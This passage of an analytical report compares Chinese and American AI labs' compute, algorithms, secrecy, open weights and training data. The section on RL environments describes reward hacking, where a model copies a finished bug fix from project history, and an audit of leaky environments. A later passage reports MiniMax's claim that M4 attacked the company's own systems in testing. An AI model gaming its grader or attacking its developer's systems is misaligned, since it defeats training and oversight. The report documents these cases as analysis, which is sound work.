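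new ratio = old ratio × gain at the larger scale ÷ gain at the smaller scale

If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, doubling the ratio would add a little over three months to the lag. This matters most if another advance as important as the transformer comes along. Smaller improvements seem to help big and small labs about equally, and the savings from sparse attention depend more on the length of the text than on the size of the training run.

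Chinese labs' own figures show roughly how fast they are improving. Applying the same rule to several of their models gives these totals:

| Model | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
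| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (September 2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain over the year from K2 to K3 is slightly below the usual estimate. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that the gain came from better data as well as better architecture. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 32 billion active weights for K2, and K3 has more than three times as many. If Moonshot trained both models on the same number of tokens, effective compute grew about eightfold, and most of that growth came from using more compute. If it trained K3 on more tokens, better methods contributed an even smaller share.

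DeepSeek's latest gain looks faster than threefold a year. In DeepSeek's own evaluation, V4.1 Flash before post-training roughly matched V4 Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. It came five months later and used 2.2 times less compute, compared with the 1.6 times less expected at a threefold annual rate. However, DeepSeek attributes part of the gain to better training data. It also says that V4.1 Flash's post-training used no new algorithms and that every substantial change was in the data.

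### Three routes for a lab short of compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether efficiency could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A shortage that large is realistic for the smaller Chinese labs, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. A lab in their position can invent better methods faster than its rivals do, replicate its rivals' methods, or use its rivals' models, mainly by training on their outputs. Only inventing can take it past the leader, because even perfect copying only brings a lab to where the leader already was. Copying still narrows the gap, though, which would make it easier to overtake the leader later.

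For each route, Epoch AI asks whether it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one. It expects richer labs, if anything, to invent faster, because they can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It puts early-career salaries at about $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It adds that the largest innovations, including transformer-based language models and reasoning models, came from Google and OpenAI. Poorer labs may still have some advantages in invention. A lab short of computing power has to look for savings, and multi-head latent attention is one result. It also risks less on an unproven idea because its training runs are smaller.

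Researchers do replicate other labs' advances. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs followed within months, some with several times less compute. But a new training run takes perhaps three months even when a lab knows exactly what to do, and it seldom does. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for their final runs, which they wouldn't need to do if copying were easy. Richer labs also copy from poorer ones, so replication doesn't reliably narrow the gap.

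Epoch AI thinks using rivals' models helps poorer labs most. It guesses, on weak evidence, that training on a stronger model's outputs can cut the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. It concludes that the three routes together probably can't offset a tenfold gap in compute, but doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough like reasoning.

This conclusion depends heavily on the tenfold figure. If the leading American lab has only 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, as Parrack estimates, a severalfold saving would close most or all of the gap. Epoch AI's argument is strongest for MiniMax, Z.ai and perhaps DeepSeek, and weaker for a company with as many chips as ByteDance.

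### Substitute or multiplier

Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum, argues that efficiency can substitute for chips. He told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had cut the complexity of attention by an order of magnitude "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as American labs had done at first.

The opposing view is that more efficient algorithms multiply whatever compute a lab has, and labs with more compute can use the same algorithms. Patel and colleagues expected Western labs to almost immediately copy any improvement DeepSeek published. They also cited Amodei's argument that more capable models are so valuable that labs put any savings into building larger ones.

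Each side is right about a different goal. Efficiency replaces chips when the goal is fixed, because a company that wants a model as good as last year's best, or good enough for most office work, needs less compute every year. Ameya Kanitkar, who co-founded the AI measurement company Larridin, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. But the frontier keeps moving, so efficiency helps a lab catch up only to the extent that its methods are better than those of the leading labs.

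That difference would have to be very large to make up for the shortage of chips. To match a rival with 3.5 times its compute, a lab needs methods 3.5 times as efficient. If methods improve threefold a year, the lab would have to be nearly 14 months ahead in methods. Against a rival with 20 times its compute, it would have to be almost 33 months ahead. DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish their methods, which makes any lead hard to keep. Even if Chinese labs made all the world's algorithmic progress and American labs took six months to adopt each improvement, Chinese methods would be about 1.7 times as efficient as American ones. At 12-fold growth a year, that would shorten the predicted lag by less than three months.

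A shared method can still help the poorer lab more if that lab spends a larger share of its compute on customers. Of the two invented labs in the discussion of experiments, the American one uses 40 units of compute for customers and 40 for experiments, and the Chinese one uses 15 and 7. If both adopt a method that halves the compute needed to serve customers and use the savings for experiments, the American lab then has 60 units for experiments and the Chinese lab has 14.5. The ratio of their experiment compute falls from nearly 6 to about 4. Much of the recent Chinese work on attention reduces the compute needed to run models in this way. But lower running costs may also bring in more customers, who would use part of the compute saved.

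Moonshot doesn't think efficiency is enough. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that open-model developers have made rapid progress on post-training and on extra compute during use, but that their models have mostly stayed at around a trillion weights. It expects the gap to the best closed models to keep growing unless pre-training grows too, so it built K3 with 2.8 trillion weights. As Amodei would predict, one of China's most efficient labs used its efficiency gains to build a bigger model.

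### How to tell who has the better algorithms

The most direct test would compare the compute used to train a Chinese and an American model of the same date, ability and training data. American labs publish neither the compute nor the methods behind their leading models, so outsiders have to estimate. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that training OpenAI's o1, which had similar results on some tests, took 4 × 10²⁵. Epoch calls its o1 figure a speculative guess and assumes that o1's base model was GPT-4o.

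At face value, the estimates imply that R1 needed ten times less compute. But GPT-4o came out eight months before R1, and if algorithms improve threefold a year, they would have become about twice as efficient in that time. That would leave a nearly fivefold difference to explain, or just over twofold if algorithms improve tenfold a year. The rest could come from better algorithms at DeepSeek, but also from training on the outputs of American models, an overestimate of o1's compute, or R1's weaker performance. Patel and colleagues point out that R1 was worse than o1 in many cases, and that DeepSeek left out tests on which R1 didn't lead.

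Low prices are poor evidence of better algorithms, because prices reflect profit margins as well as compute. Patel and colleagues suspected DeepSeek of selling access to R1 at cost to win customers. They also noted that a month before R1, Google had released a reasoning model that was considerably cheaper to use and scored higher on the few tests for which Google had published results. Judging algorithms by price would therefore put Google ahead of DeepSeek.

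American companies that publish their designs sometimes use the same ones as Chinese companies. Raschka finds that K3's version of the mixture of experts, which compresses the data before it reaches the experts, is essentially the one in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. This doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use in their best models. Those three companies can read every Chinese paper, so their methods should be at least as good as the published ones wherever switching is worth the effort, and any unpublished methods would put them further ahead.

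A Chinese model that matched a new American one within weeks, with much less compute and without its makers having access to American outputs, would be stronger evidence of a Chinese lead in algorithms. A Chinese lab that rented as many chips as an American one and still fell months behind could be evidence of an American lead, although better data could also explain that result. An American lab could settle part of the question by releasing a model with its full training record, or former employees could describe methods that no Chinese paper contains. Until such evidence appears, the fourfold advantage that DeepSeek seems to have had with V4 can't be credited to its algorithms alone.

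## What published architectures and open weights pass on

American labs used to publish most of the details that outsiders now have to estimate. Google researchers described the transformer in full in 2017. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size (175 billion weights), the amount of training text (300 billion tokens) and the sources of that text.

In 2022 DeepMind published a rule for spending a compute budget. Its researchers trained hundreds of models of different sizes and found that a model gets the most out of its compute with about 20 tokens of text per weight. At six operations per weight per token, that gives

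best number of weights = √(compute ÷ 120)

GPT-3 took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. By this rule OpenAI should have spent them on a model with about 51 billion weights, less than a third of GPT-3's size, and given it a trillion tokens, more than three times as much text. Any lab that read the paper could avoid the same mistake. (Labs now often go far beyond 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model costs less to run.)

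OpenAI stopped publishing such details in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer trained on public and licensed data and refined with human feedback. It withheld the size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method, citing competition and safety, so outsiders had to guess. According to *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), one guess at GPT-4's size implied 28 trillion tokens of training text, 20 times the largest dataset anyone had reported. For later models, OpenAI has published a scattered mixture of system cards, launch posts and model pages, as *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes.

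Chinese labs have moved toward releasing their models openly. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, counts 32 Chinese open models up to 2022 and 337 up to 2025. The American total grew from 213 to 622, but American labs keep their best models closed. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI scores the open model at 140.8 points and GPT-5 at 150, a gap of about eight months at the frontier's recent pace.

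### If architectures are public

People who blame the lag on data often start by ruling out architecture. Their argument has two premises:

1. Chinese labs know the architectures of the best American models.
2. A design that both sides know gives neither side an advantage.

If both are true, architecture can't explain the lag.

The first premise was roughly true until 2022, but outsiders can't check whether it still is. They know that the leading models descend from the transformer. Anyone can also read the design of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from its weights, and it is a mixture of experts built from familiar parts. This is only mild evidence that OpenAI has no radically different architecture, because a company that wanted to protect one would be unlikely to release it in a free model.

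The second premise holds for old ideas like the transformer but less well for new ones, which take a lab months to test and build into a model. Some designs also help labs with more chips the most, because the benefit of these designs grows with scale.

The Chinese labs' own work is better evidence against architecture as the cause of the gap. DeepSeek and Moonshot have designed some of the most efficient published forms of attention.

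Even so, the argument rules out only published designs. It says nothing about unpublished methods, which were Aschenbrenner's concern.

### What a paper leaves out

A good technical report gives the design of the network and some of the training settings, such as how far each update moves the weights. It usually leaves out the exact mixture of training data, most of the failed experiments, much of the software that keeps thousands of chips working together, and many details of post-training. DeepSeek described how it stabilised V4, which is unusual. Released weights reveal the exact architecture, but not how to train the next model.

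The omissions hampered ByteDance when it tried to reproduce DeepSeek's reinforcement learning in early 2025. Its researchers, working with Tsinghua University, started from the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model DeepSeek had used in one experiment and used the algorithm DeepSeek had named. According to *DAPO* (2025), their first run scored 30 on a mathematics competition, compared with DeepSeek's 47. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details.

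One problem was the algorithm's limit on how much an update can raise the probability of a token, usually 20%. A token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so the model hardly learns from unusual steps that turn out well, and its answers become nearly identical. ByteDance raised the limit to 28% and, with several other changes, reached 50 points in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. A revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the corresponding setting for R1 as 10, or 1,000%, and reports that a lower value can hurt performance and a higher one can make training unstable.

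ByteDance published that result eight weeks after R1 came out. It has plenty of chips and good engineers, so the missing details delayed it by weeks rather than years, at least for a small model and one kind of problem. Less well-equipped groups did worse. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) retested several attempts to improve DeepSeek's smallest R1 model by reinforcement learning, and only one, DeepScaleR, improved robustly across the tests. Another project's reported gains of 10% to 15% disappeared in the retest. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, found that many critical details remained undisclosed, although projects such as Open-R1 had set out to rebuild the whole training process in public (*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities*, 2025).

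### How long o1's method stayed secret

ByteDance had a paper to work from, but DeepSeek had much less when OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and that more training and more time to think both improved the results. It didn't publish the algorithm, the training problems or the reward. It also hid the model's reasoning from users, which prevents direct imitation, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out. DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its method on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's release.

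Outsiders had worked out the general direction by then. In December, researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere published *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a plan for reproducing o1. The plan rightly centered on reinforcement learning, but it also gave a crucial role to searching through many possible solutions. DeepSeek's recipe was simpler, because for reasoning problems it mostly rewarded final answers that a program could check. In February, *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) still called o1's precise techniques "largely a mystery".

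Epoch AI compares cases like this to the four-minute mile. Once one lab shows that something is possible, others stop worrying that the effort will be wasted and commit people and chips to it. OpenAI could hide its methods but not the fact that they worked, and knowing this was probably more useful to DeepSeek than many of the details.

The four months between o1 and R1 are a poor estimate of how long secrets last in general, though. DeepSeek had a head start, because in February 2024, seven months before o1 launched, it had published the algorithm it later used for R1. Press reports described a reasoning project at OpenAI in November 2023. If o1 grew out of that project, OpenAI was ahead for about 14 months, ten of them before the launch. Secrecy seems to have protected OpenAI's lead far better before the launch than after it.

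DeepSeek has been accused of training on OpenAI's outputs. If it did, the four months partly reflect what it could get from OpenAI's products, and not only how quickly it could rediscover a method. R1 was also weaker than o1 in many respects, so DeepSeek had not recovered everything.

Other advances have taken longer to reproduce. The academics who rebuilt AlphaFold 2 in seven months knew its general design but not its exact architecture or training methods, and their system scored about 80% on a standard test, compared with 90% for the original. Chinese labs took nine months to surpass o3 and 14 to surpass GPT-4, although compute must have contributed to both delays. The main idea behind o1 can be stated in a sentence, and a lab can try it on mathematics problems with modest resources. An advantage consisting of hundreds of small choices about data and training would be much harder to guess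 from a product launch.

### Borrowing in both directions

Chinese developers built heavily on Western open models at first, especially Meta's Llama. When the Beijing start-up 01.AI released its Yi model in November 2023, users noticed that it had Llama's architecture with a few parts renamed. 01.AI said it had trained the weights itself, so it had borrowed Llama's design but not the weights Meta had used its compute to train. DeepSeek used both the design and the weights when it built some of the smaller versions of R1 on Llama 3.

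By the end of 2025 Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Llama as the most popular model to build on. Luong reports that developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of it. One of them, ByteDance's small model for captioning videos, was the most downloaded model on the sharing platform Hugging Face late that year. Chinese labs therefore save each other work as well as learning from America, which helps explain how so many of them stay close to the best Chinese model.

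American companies now use Chinese weights too. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor, then worth around $30 billion, launched Composer 2 as its own model. Within a day a developer found an internal label showing that Cursor had built it on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Wang (2026), in *中国大模型的集体隐形出海*. Wang adds that Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, and Thomson Reuters have also switched to Chinese open models, partly because they fear losing access to closed ones. That fear has some basis, because a company can withdraw a closed model but can't switch off one that a customer has already downloaded. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two strongest models, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone for 18 days.

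Open weights and published methods affect the lag differently. Cursor got a cheaper product from Moonshot's weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic would gain little from those weights because their own are stronger. Both can gain more from Chinese methods, such as the very large mixtures of experts that Luong credits DeepSeek with popularising in open models. The leading American labs share much less in return.

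### What researchers carry with them

A researcher who changes jobs can pass on knowledge that papers and weights don't contain, such as which ideas failed, how large an experiment must be for its results to be trusted, and what to do when a training run goes wrong. One person from DeepSeek's team could probably have spared ByteDance much of its trouble. Changing jobs is lawful as long as the researcher doesn't take documents or disclose trade secrets, though it can be hard to separate trade secrets from general experience.

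Some of this knowledge reaches China when researchers move there. Yao Shunyu joined Tencent after working in America for several years, including time at OpenAI. But Epoch AI finds that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and that people move toward the richer labs as well as away from them. Liang said in his 2024 interview that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek's V2 had come back from overseas. That team introduced multi-head latent attention, so a Chinese lab can make important advances in architecture without hiring from America.

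American labs may benefit more from this kind of exchange because so many of them are in and around San Francisco. Epoch AI has heard a rumor that Anthropic, a short walk from OpenAI, reproduced o1's kind of reasoning about two weeks after the announcement, while DeepSeek took four months. Anthropic also had more compute and may already have been working on the same idea, so local conversations can't explain all of the difference. No one has measured how much of the lag comes from being far from these conversations.

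### Would more secrecy help?

The case for secrecy is strongest for methods that nobody outside a lab has seen. If secrecy made Chinese methods six months older, it would add almost three months to the predicted lag. OpenAI's other reason, safety, applies most clearly to weights, because a developer can't recall them if they prove dangerous.

The main objection is that Chinese labs can rediscover what American labs don't publish. American labs largely stopped publishing in 2023, and the Chinese lag has since fallen from 14 months for GPT-4 to between four and nine months for most of 2026. The lag might have fallen further if American labs had kept publishing, and Chinese labs may have replaced the papers with distillation or leaks, so this doesn't prove that secrecy is useless. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese labs depend on new American papers. They already have the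 older ones, which nobody can withdraw.

Government restrictions on publication would also have little effect on the leading labs, which already publish little. They would mostly affect universities and smaller companies, whose papers American labs read too. The leading labs would do better to protect their unpublished methods and consider what a launch reveals.

Secrecy has disadvantages for a lab. Outsiders can't find its mistakes or build improvements it could adopt, and researchers who want recognition may prefer an employer that lets them publish. A lab with few chips loses the most. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases help Chinese start-ups attract investors and talent, and that they suit companies without enough chips to serve users while training the next model. OpenAI needs these benefits less. The difference in openness may therefore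 reflect the two sides' circumstances more than their principles, and a Chinese lab with more chips and customers might become more secretive.

### Chinese labs start to hold back

Most of Alibaba's Qwen models are open, but the company has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. The success of DeepSeek's R1 led other companies to open their models for a time. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it opened ERNIE 4.5.

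In 2026, both financial and safety concerns began to favor keeping models closed. Goldman Sachs suggested in July that Chinese labs could charge cloud companies for hosting their open models (Dina, 2026, *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says*). That month, policy analysts warned that Beijing might soon change its rules on open weights (Shen, 2026, *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open source but also for AI to stay secure and controllable, and the government allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.

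The clearest change came on 3 December, when DeepSeek published a risk policy that sets conditions for releasing weights. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels, which DeepSeek assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model below the best open model can be released after ordinary safety tests. One that equals or beats the best open model needs further analysis and approval from an internal committee of at least seven people. One that reaches the level of the best closed models can be released only if DeepSeek shows a wide margin of safety. DeepSeek tests the weights without the safeguards it runs on its own servers, because people who download a model don't get those safeguards.

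DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, and the policy may block very little. But any DeepSeek model that set a new record for open models in one of the four areas would need the committee's approval. MiniMax has gone further, holding back some of M4's capabilities from the public release and offering them only to a few Chinese research institutions, according to Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, an article in the state-run Global Times. MiniMax said that M4 had broken published encryption schemes and attacked the company's own systems during testing.

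If more Chinese labs hold back their strongest models, public tests will make the lag look longer than it is. Chinese labs would also lose access to each other's best work, and the leading American labs would lose mainly the methods that Chinese labs now publish with their weights.

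## Training data, human feedback and reinforcement learning

People who say the American lead comes from data usually mean better text for pre-training or better human feedback afterwards. Since 2024, labs have also come to depend on tasks that a computer can grade, and it is easier to find evidence that China is short of these tasks than that it is short of text.

### Text for pre-training

English dominates the public web. Z Finance (2026), in *大模型数据的隐秘江湖*, a Chinese article on the data trade, cites statistics that English makes up more than 52% of the web and Chinese about 1.3%. These figures are only a rough guide because they mix counts of websites with counts of crawled pages. Z Finance adds that the best Chinese writing is inside large apps that crawlers can't read, while AI-written rehashes fill the open Chinese web.

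The English web gives American labs little advantage, because Chinese labs can download it too. DeepSeek trained V4.1 Flash on 45 trillion tokens. Meta, one of the few large American companies to publish such figures, reported about 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. Tencent and ByteDance also own some of the apps that block other companies' crawlers.

Selecting the right data matters more than having a lot of it. In 2024 DeepSeek's engineers trained a simple classifier to recognize web pages with good mathematics, ran it over a public web archive, checked by hand which sites it had missed, and retrained it. After four rounds they had 120 billion tokens of mathematical text. Their DeepSeekMath model, with 7 billion weights, scored 36% on a test of competition problems. Google's Minerva, which was almost two years older and had 540 billion weights, had scored 34%. So at least one Chinese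 lab was already very good at filtering data in 2024, when Liang guessed that Chinese labs got half as much out of their data.

Labs also use models to reword the text they have, which requires chips but no human writers. Moonshot did this with its best factual texts for Kimi K2. An early version trained ten times on the originals correctly answered 24% of a set of short factual questions, while one trained once on each of ten different rewordings correctly answered 29%.

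American labs license some text as well. Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year. Nobody outside these companies knows how much such deals improve a model. At least one Chinese lab has used books without a license. DeepSeek's researchers wrote in 2024 that they had used 860,000 English books from Anna's Archive, an unauthorized online library, to train a model that reads images.

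Chinese censorship rules apply to training data too. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers of public chatbots are supposed to reject any source in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, a definition that covers a lot of political speech. The rules change how Chinese models answer questions about Tibet or Taiwan, but models learn little about programming or mathematics from political text. The rules may still have side effects. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code 19% of the time when given neutral prompts and 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial site in Tibet. No one seems to have measured a general loss of ability, and DeepSeek's V4 matched the frontier of early 2026 in competition mathematics, so any loss there must be small.

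### How human feedback trains a model

RLHF starts with demonstrations. People write good answers to thousands of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. The lab then has the model write several answers to each new prompt and asks people which they prefer, since comparing two answers is quicker than writing one.

Next, the lab trains another network, the reward model, to predict these choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

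P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

where σ is the function CAISI uses in its scoring. Suppose the reward model gives a 1.5 and b 0.5. The difference is 1, so it predicts that people will choose a 73% of the time. If a rater does choose a, training pushes the two numbers slightly further apart. If the rater chooses b, training pushes them together nearly three times as hard, because the reward model had given that choice only a 27% chance.

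Finally, the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The lab subtracts a penalty, whose strength is β, for drifting away from the starting model:

objective = average of [r(answer) − β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability)]

Suppose the starting model gives answer a 20% of the time and b 80%, so the odds of a are 1 to 4. If the reward for a is higher by 1, the best trade-off multiplies those odds by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the odds rise 2.7-fold and the model gives a about 40% of the time. If β is 0.1, they rise 22,000-fold and the model almost never gives b. A strong penalty therefore discards some of the feedback, while a weak one lets the model exploit the reward model's mistakes, for example by writing long, confident answers that score well but are wrong.

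OpenAI's InstructGPT paper made this method famous in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked answers. Raters then preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-3. The small model followed instructions better, though it contained no more knowledge than GPT-3. A lab without good raters was at a real disadvantage at that time.

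Human feedback in this sense doesn't seem to explain today's lag, because Chinese models do best where people vote on answers. The gap on Arena in March 2026 was 39 points, which means voters were split almost evenly, and Kimi K3 later took first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking. Labs can tune their models to please Arena's voters, so the ranking may overstate how good some of them are. But a lab that can do that evidently has enough preference data, or some substitute for it. Chinese models do much worse at porting programs and attacking simulated networks, where a computer can check the result.

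### When a program does the grading

A lab doesn't need a reward model for problems with a checkable answer. To train R1-Zero, an experimental model published alongside R1, DeepSeek started from the V3 base model, skipped the demonstrations, and rewarded correct final answers and the use of a required format. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 16% to 71%.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group-relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model tries each problem several times, 16 in the case of R1-Zero, and the algorithm compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

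advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. GRPO makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. The usual method before GRPO needed another large network to predict how well the model would do on each problem. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and compute.

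If every attempt at a problem fails, or every attempt succeeds, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the problem. Chris Barber and JS Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several said they wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but only a 28% chance in 16. A lab with plenty of chips can therefore learn from harder problems than a lab that can make only a few attempts at each, even if both have the same set of problems.

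DeepSeek still used human judgement to train R1. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples. It later added reward models, trained on preferences, for helpfulness and safety.

### Tasks, graders and rubrics

Reinforcement learning environments extend this method from exam questions to work tasks. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a table, or a software project with a bug to fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main difficulty was producing more tasks without lowering their quality, and that a good environment must above all be hard to cheat. For example, a model may find the finished bug fix in the project's history and copy it, earning the full reward without learning how to fix bugs.

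Some Chinese environments have this flaw. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments that the phone maker Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the project's history. CMLKevin and Sun want to audit such environments for Chinese labs, so they have an interest in finding problems, and Xiaomi is only one company. American labs complain about poor environments too. One researcher told Barber and Denain that everyone uses AI to build buggy copies of websites, and that many of them are useless.

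Many valuable skills have no simple check. Tests can show that a program runs, but not whether its design will cause trouble in a year. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an investigation of Chinese data suppliers, gives the example of a boss who writes only that he wants to go to Shanghai next week to see someone. An assistant has to work out from emails and calendars whom he means and when they can meet, and whether the plan is good depends partly on how the people involved feel about it.

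Labs handle such tasks with rubrics, which are lists of conditions that an expert writes and another model uses to check answers. Some tasks need 40 or 50 conditions, and a few need over a hundred. In 2022 raters picked the better of several answers, but now a lawyer or banker spends hours writing down what a good answer must contain. This work is scarce and expensive, and it is the strongest remaining argument that America leads in human feedback.

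### What each side spends

Nobody publishes reliable totals. *Feeding the machine*, a magazine feature on the data industry, cites rough estimates from investors and insiders that companies spend more than $10 billion a year on training data, with about five companies accounting for most of it. According to 黄 (2026), in *本周AI项目推荐*, Handshake, which sells such data, says leading AI companies spend close to $1 billion a year on human data, but it isn't clear whether that means each company or several together. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024, before Meta absorbed most of the company. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments, though it may not have done so. Several of these estimates suggest that the industry as a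 whole spends billions of dollars.

EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* gives the main figure for Chinese spending, citing a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Forbes got the number from two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. Z Finance puts China's entire core budget for advanced data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or a little under $300 million. Both figures can be right only if the $500 million includes a lot of simpler labeling.

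At face value, the American figure of $10 billion is 20 times the Chinese figure of $500 million. Adding all of Z Finance's figure to the Chinese side would lower the ratio to about 13 to 1. Neither ratio counts the work labs do in-house, which may be a larger share of the total in China. Still, the gap is about as large as the gap in revenue, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic.

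Prices differ much less. Barber and Denain heard that American labs usually pay $200 to $2,000 for a task with its grader. Huxiu reports that Chinese labs pay 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $140 to $420) for a record of a user's actions, and around 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) for a complete record of complex office work. These are different products, but the prices suggest that the best data isn't cheap in China despite the country's cheap labor.

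### Who supplies the Chinese labs

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026 and asked whether they bought environments as American labs do. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he reports that they found outside data relatively poor and that it was often better to make their own. Researchers spend a good deal of their time building environments, and ByteDance and Alibaba also have in-house labeling teams. Someone else on the trip warns in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that the people they met were doing their best to make a good impression. That would give the labs a reason to play down purchases, but little reason to invent a weak domestic data industry.

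Z Finance describes how ordering data from outside contractors can go wrong. A Beijing lab ordered 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming at 50 yuan each. The main contractor passed the work on for 30 yuan, the next one for 12 to 15, and the students who did the work earned 1.5 to 3 yuan per item. Labs usually check only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so contractors polish the first 5% and use scripts to produce the rest. Z Finance takes this single example from another Chinese outlet, but it fits what the labs told Lambert.

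American companies mostly outsource annotation to specialist firms and online platforms. Chinese companies keep it in-house or send it to inland cities, where local governments and private firms often run labeling centers together, according to *Global data empires* (Wu et al., 2025). The state helps with cheap loans and office space, according to ARI (2025), an American advocacy group. These centers developed through work such as marking street signs in photographs for self-driving cars, which does little to prepare workers to judge a contract.

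China is now developing suppliers of expert annotation. In June 2026 the National Data Administration called for more industry experts in annotation. Alibaba's Siriser platform and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers and architects 100 to 500 yuan for tasks that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). UniPat, a data company less than a year old, was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with Alibaba and Tencent among the investors. Huxiu estimates that the Chinese market is six months to a year behind the American one.

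Chinese labs also buy from American companies. EconoTimes lists nine American vendors that ChinaTalk linked to work for Chinese labs, though the evidence varied by company and some may not have sold environments. According to data ChinaTalk reviewed, one of them, Mercor, sold Alibaba environments for software engineering. SemiAnalysis believes that another, Surge AI, sold Moonshot and Z.ai environments that played a major part in improving Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. A supplier told Huxiu, however, that Moonshot rarely buys outside data, and neither account comes with documents.

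In a test it published, Mercor trained Qwen3.5, one of Alibaba's open models, on 1,928 tasks written by its specialists. The model's first-attempt success rate on a separate set of 480 tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At the usual prices, the training tasks would have cost $0.4 million to $3.9 million. Mercor was advertising its own product and probably tested the model on similar work, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks. But the architecture and pre-training stayed the same, so this is one of the cleaner demonstrations that better tasks alone can improve a Chinese model.

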